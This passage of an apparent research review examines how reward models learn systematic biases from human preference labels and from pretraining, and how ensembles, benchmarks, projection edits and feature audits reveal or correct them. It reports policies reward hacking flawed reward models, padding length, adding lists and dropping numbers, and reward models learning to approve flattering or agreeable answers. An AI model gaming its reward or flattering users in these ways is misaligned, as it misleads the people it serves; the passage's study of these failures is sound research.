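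Robust losses and pretrained features can complement each other, as they did in GRAM. The loss determines how much each label counts, and the features determine which patterns the model can easily learn from the labels. But neither shows which consistent patterns are mistakes. If annotators reliably prefer longer responses, a robust loss may even preserve that preference by treating the labels that contradict it as errors.

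### Whether a benchmark would reveal a systematic error

Researchers judge most of these methods by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, whose labels also contain errors. Suppose again that annotators choose by quality plus half of length, and that they also label the benchmark. A reward model that has learned their rule scores 100% and one that has learned quality alone scores 85%, so the biased model ranks first. If the benchmark's labels were correct apart from 25% random flips, the unbiased model would score 75% and the biased one 68%, which is a smaller gap than with fully correct labels but the same order.

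A benchmark labelled by annotators with a different bias is more revealing. If they preferred shorter responses just as strongly, the unbiased model would score 85% and the biased one 70%. Testing on other datasets, as Le and colleagues do, can expose a bias that a held-out part of the training data would not reveal, provided the other datasets do not share it. In all three of their helpfulness datasets, the preferred response was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs. Longer answers may often be better, but if these figures partly reflect a bias, it favours longer responses in all three datasets, and training on one and testing on another would not reveal it.

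Using a stronger reward model as the true judge has the same limitation. The judge in GRM's noise test was itself trained on Unified-Feedback. It could detect the flips that Yang and colleagues added, but it would probably share any bias in the original labels.

Benchmarks are more useful when they separate quality from the property that annotators may favor. RewardBench partly does this with its two sets of chat comparisons. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemma model, trained on 400,000 labels without anchoring, scored 95.5% on the set that favors longer responses but 38.0%, worse than guessing, on the set that favors simpler ones. Its 68.2% average over all of RewardBench does not show this weakness.

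The same model trained on 40,000 labels had scored 37.3% on the set that favors simpler responses, so ten times as many labels barely changed the result. With 400,000 labels, GRM raised the score to 42.1%, which is still below chance. Both results are what one would expect from a systematic error that the pretrained features can easily express.

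## What trained reward models keep from pretraining and what they take from labels

A reward model that scores long responses too highly may have learned to do so from its labels, its pretraining, or both, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on a benchmark. Researchers can separate the two sources by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Some have trained different language models on the same comparisons, and others have compared a reward model before and after training on a set of labels. None of these studies added random errors to the labels, so they provide evidence about where biases come from but little about how much noise a method can tolerate.

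### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so a researcher can find a reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers to a question by scoring every token as an answer. This is called an exhaustive token search. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, build on an earlier search with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same comparisons. The one based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

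To see whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They reworded the question to make 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary on every prompt would have required too much computation, so they ranked only nouns from a dictionary psychologists had compiled. The dictionary has one list for agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "capability"), and one for communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

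When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families still had more communion words than agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens of the whole vocabulary. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Model size may also have contributed to the differences, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion.

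The same lean exists in the language models themselves. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to each noun as an answer, and found the same pattern both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions with pretraining only. They also compared the two families token by token. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, its score is

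½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would generate from dominating the ranking. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the difference generally grew with model size.

### Retraining on identical comparisons

Public reward models differ in their data, training methods and base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. They used the same comparisons and settings for both, and trained with LoRA, which allowed the labels to change the features. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the full token search.

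With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four as the labels moved the models toward each other. The Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and fell for "decision". The ranks of agency and communion words then stabilized about a third of the way through training, and the gap never closed.

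Other scores kept changing after the gap had settled. Based on the reported rank correlations, about one in eight random pairs of tokens changed order in the Llama model between step 4,000 and the end of training at step 9,578. So the gap did not persist just because training had stopped having an effect, although many of those tokens are obscure symbols. The curve also comes from a single prompt and one training run per model.

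The gap between Gemma and Llama shrank with more comparisons. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, Christian and colleagues found that roughly 100,000 were needed to mitigate it. That threshold is approximate, since only the largest run exceeded it. Every run made two passes over its data, so the largest had about eight times as many training steps as the smallest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of longer training.

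A third base model, Qwen, leaned even further toward communion than Gemma. Training on Skywork did not bring its ranks closer to the others' and, if anything, moved them further away. Its gaps with both Gemma and Llama remained after about 100,000 comparisons.

Public reward models trained with GRM, the method that preserves a language model's ability to write, used the largest dataset in the comparison. The Gemma and Llama versions still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference comparisons, as one would expect if anchoring preserves a model's leanings along with its useful features. However, Christian and colleagues did not train these models, which used different data and settings, and they say that isolating GRM's effect would take a more targeted experiment.

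### What a lasting gap means

The gap may last because the pretrained features are hard to change by training on labels, or because these labels contain almost no information about agency and communion, so training on them would do little to change how the model scores either one.

To see how the second explanation could work, suppose both reward models learn from the labels to reward answers that fit the question, and each has a pretrained feature for this. In the Llama model the feature is 2.0 for "Freedom" and 1.5 for "Love", and in the Gemma model these values are swapped. If the comparisons are all about recipes and code, the two models can predict every label equally well and still rank these two words differently. Another 100,000 comparisons about recipes would not remove this difference, but a few dozen about freedom and love might.

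Christian and colleagues did not try adding such comparisons, but they ran a related test to check their scoring formula. They trained a Gemma language model to answer the question about the best thing with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". After 50 passes over 360 examples, it gave one of the ten words in response to every held-out prompt. A small amount of data was enough to change its answers when the data addressed them directly. This is indirect evidence about adding comparisons, because the model was copying answers and not learning a reward from comparisons. It agrees with the image experiments in which Salman and colleagues could correct a bias only when the unwanted feature varied in the new data.

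The Skywork results are harder to interpret. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early, which suggests that the comparisons contained some relevant information, but the same comparisons did not bring Qwen any closer.

One-word answers are also unlike the responses that reward models usually score. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that it is unclear how far token searches apply to the prompts people really use. Christian and colleagues reply that earlier searches for multi-token answers gave similar results.

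The experiment shows that when the labels don't determine which answer a reward model scores higher, the choice of base model can, without the developer noticing. A gap between two models doesn't show which of them is wrong, though. "Freedom" and "Love" are both reasonable answers, and nobody asked a group of people to rank the words for comparison. Even if the gap had closed, the two models might have agreed on something most people would reject.

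### Errors shared by reward models with the same pretraining

If pretraining settles some of what the labels leave open, reward models with the same pretraining should also make some of the same mistakes. This matters for ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models so that the errors of one partly cancel those of another. Suppose that five models each have errors with a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the averaged error is then

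ρ + (1 − ρ)/5.

This is 0.52 when the correlation ρ is 0.4, and 0.84 when ρ is 0.8. Adding more models cannot bring it below ρ.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of this overlap comes from pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds. Within each task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

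The reward models agreed much less when each had to pick the best of many responses to a prompt. The table shows how often two of them made the same pick from 64 summaries or 32 chatbot responses.

| Task and reward model size | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| Summaries, 3 billion parameters | 43.3% | 26.2% |
| Chatbot responses, 220 million parameters | 54.8% | 31.8% |
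| Chatbot responses, 3 billion parameters | 46.6% | 34.5% |

Models with the same pretraining agreed partly because they overestimated the same summaries. The summaries that a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored highest out of 64 received an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from reward models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from those with different pretraining. Rescoring with same-pretraining models therefore revealed less than half of the apparent overestimate of 0.53. For the smallest models, it revealed about a quarter of the overestimate.

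Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models and used each ensemble to pick the best of 64 summaries from a policy. They then used a larger reward model to compare each pick with an ordinary summary from the same policy. The pick was rated better 90.0% of the time when the five models had different pretraining and 87.3% when they shared it, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have missed errors that came from that data.

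The difference was greater in policy training, which can move responses much further from those in the comparisons. With the smallest reward models and a weak penalty for drifting from the starting policy, chatbot responses averaged a judge score of −0.35 after training on a single reward model. The average rose to 0.04 with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and to 1.22 with one whose members had different pretraining. Doubling the penalty improved the three scores to 1.03, 1.50 and 1.75, which indicates that the weaker penalty had allowed reward hacking even with the best ensemble.

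Every member of an ensemble made some of the same errors, whatever its pretraining seed. In the chatbot task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparisons were lists. After policy training on an ensemble whose members were pretrained differently, roughly half of the responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gives a policy fewer chances to be wrong.

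The experiment does not establish where these common errors came from, because all the models shared an architecture, a source of web text and a set of labels. An ensemble that combined Llama, Gemma and Qwen would vary the pretraining more, but its members would still share any bias in the labels they were all trained on. Several reward heads on one set of frozen features would vary the pretraining least, and none of them could use information missing from those features.

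### Biases learned from the labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, of which only the later one was trained on HH-RLHF. A GPT-4 model recorded which of 19 features each response in the dataset had. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were "spoilers" that a reward model might learn by accident. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward score with the others held constant.

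Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the earlier version and raised it by 2.09 in the later one. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on these labels therefore made the reward model favor harmless responses and weakened its existing bias toward eloquence. That bias may not have come from pretraining, because the earlier version had already been trained on three other datasets.

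The later version still ranked 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs against their labels, a result Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. This may not be a fault. If about 25% of these labels are wrong, as earlier estimates suggest, a reward model that ignored the errors would disagree with about that share of the labels. GPT-4's judgments give this explanation some support. Where GPT-4 had a preference, it agreed with 86% of the labels that both versions had followed, but with only 34% of those that both had contradicted. However, Revel and colleagues also raise the possibility that GPT-4 and the reward model learned similar standards of helpfulness from similar pretraining text, which they could not test without access to that text.

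Tone still affected the result. When a language model rewrote some responses without changing their meaning, the later version's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that it would switch from favoring the chosen response to favoring the rejected one were 13% higher if the rewriting had made the chosen response less positive.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models trained on Skywork for biases learned from labels. They rewrote responses to exaggerate length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one property at a time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per property. On average, the exaggerated property had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs overall, and in more than half of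 the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

The training labels contained milder versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Such a small imbalance is enough to produce a strong bias. If two responses differ only in jargon, a Bradley-Terry model that fits these labels perfectly gives the one with jargon a lead of

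log(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18.

This lead correctly predicts how often annotators chose the response with jargon, 54.4% of the time, but it also ranks that response first every time. A policy trained on the scores would score higher by adding jargon wherever it could. This may explain part of what Bharadwaj and colleagues describe as reward models amplifying their training data, and it can happen even when the model is fitted correctly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the same effect for length, where a mild imbalance in the labels becomes a strong correlation between length and reward.

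An imbalance in the labels is not always a bias. For example, experts may use more technical terms and also write better answers, so annotators may choose answers with jargon without liking the jargon itself. This would fit the finding that people liked jargon less when it was the only thing that changed.

The evidence that labels teach flattery is weaker than commonly believed. The four reward models chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on chatbot responses, and 1.5 points in Community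 Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The margin was often largest where the user was right.

The exceptions depend on the dataset. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena could therefore learn to approve of a user's bad behavior toward a friend, but one trained on Community Alignment probably would not.

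### Correcting a bias after it appears

Developers who know about a bias can add preference labels that penalize it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had a given property, rewrote the rejected response to exaggerate that property, and continued training the reward models on the new pairs. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change in RewardBench accuracy. Disagreement rose by about four or five points for list structure and flattery, where the reward models had not been more biased than people before the added training.

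Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for length can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models picked correct solutions to school mathematics problems over wrong ones. The correct solutions were either concise or padded to an average of 477 words. An older model picked the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded. All five models were also less accurate when the correct answer began with a statement that the speaker was not entirely sure, with an average drop of 22.6%.

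Fein and colleagues removed some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the features of padded solutions and of concise ones, and took the direction p from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. Before the reward head computes a score, the method subtracts the part of the features h that lies along p:

h − (p·h)p.

Removing a single direction reduced the biases related to length, expressed doubt and the order of answers. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models, which no single direction captured. One would expect this difference from the theory of disentanglement, since removing a direction is safe only if it represents the bias and little else. The poor result for writing style also adds to the concern about a possible style bias in POLAR, which learns to recognize language models before it learns from labels.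 *BiasReducer* (2026) applies a similar edit to the reward head and chooses which properties to correct for each new dataset.

All these remedies require someone to identify the bias first, and a high benchmark score does not rule out unidentified biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a reward model's benchmark rank does not predict its gender or occupational bias.

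### Finding out what the labels reward

Movva and colleagues use a form of two-stage training to find biases that nobody has named. They use a text-embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then take the difference between the two lists in each comparison. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. This stage uses no preference labels. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers discard descriptions that fail a statistical check on new pairs. Finally, they use a logistic regression to estimate which features the annotators favored, holding length constant.

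Averaged over seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting preferences. In a dataset where annotators explained their choices in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for the same number of inactive features.

Preferences differed sharply between datasets, so a developer who mixes the datasets is training on contradictory labels. HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset, and the response it was compared with often contained unsafe material. Reddit users favored jokes and slang, but HH-RLHF annotators did not.

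Because each feature has a description, people can decide which preferences to reject. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a Llama reward model on the result. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where random guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other tests barely changed. A loss function designed for randomly flipped labels would probably not have helped, because the voters were consistent.

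The descriptions still need interpretation. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Reversing those labels would have rewarded irrelevant answers, but keeping them unchanged could produce a reward model that penalizes sustainability even when a user asks about it. Adding comparisons in which sustainability is relevant may be a better remedy.

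Such an audit could also help explain the lasting gap between Gemma and Llama. If the responses in Skywork rarely differ in how much they emphasize agency or communion, its labels could not have corrected either model. But the audit can detect only what its features represent. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. On those questions, their method could show that annotators favor confident or well-formatted answers, but not whether they favor correct ones.
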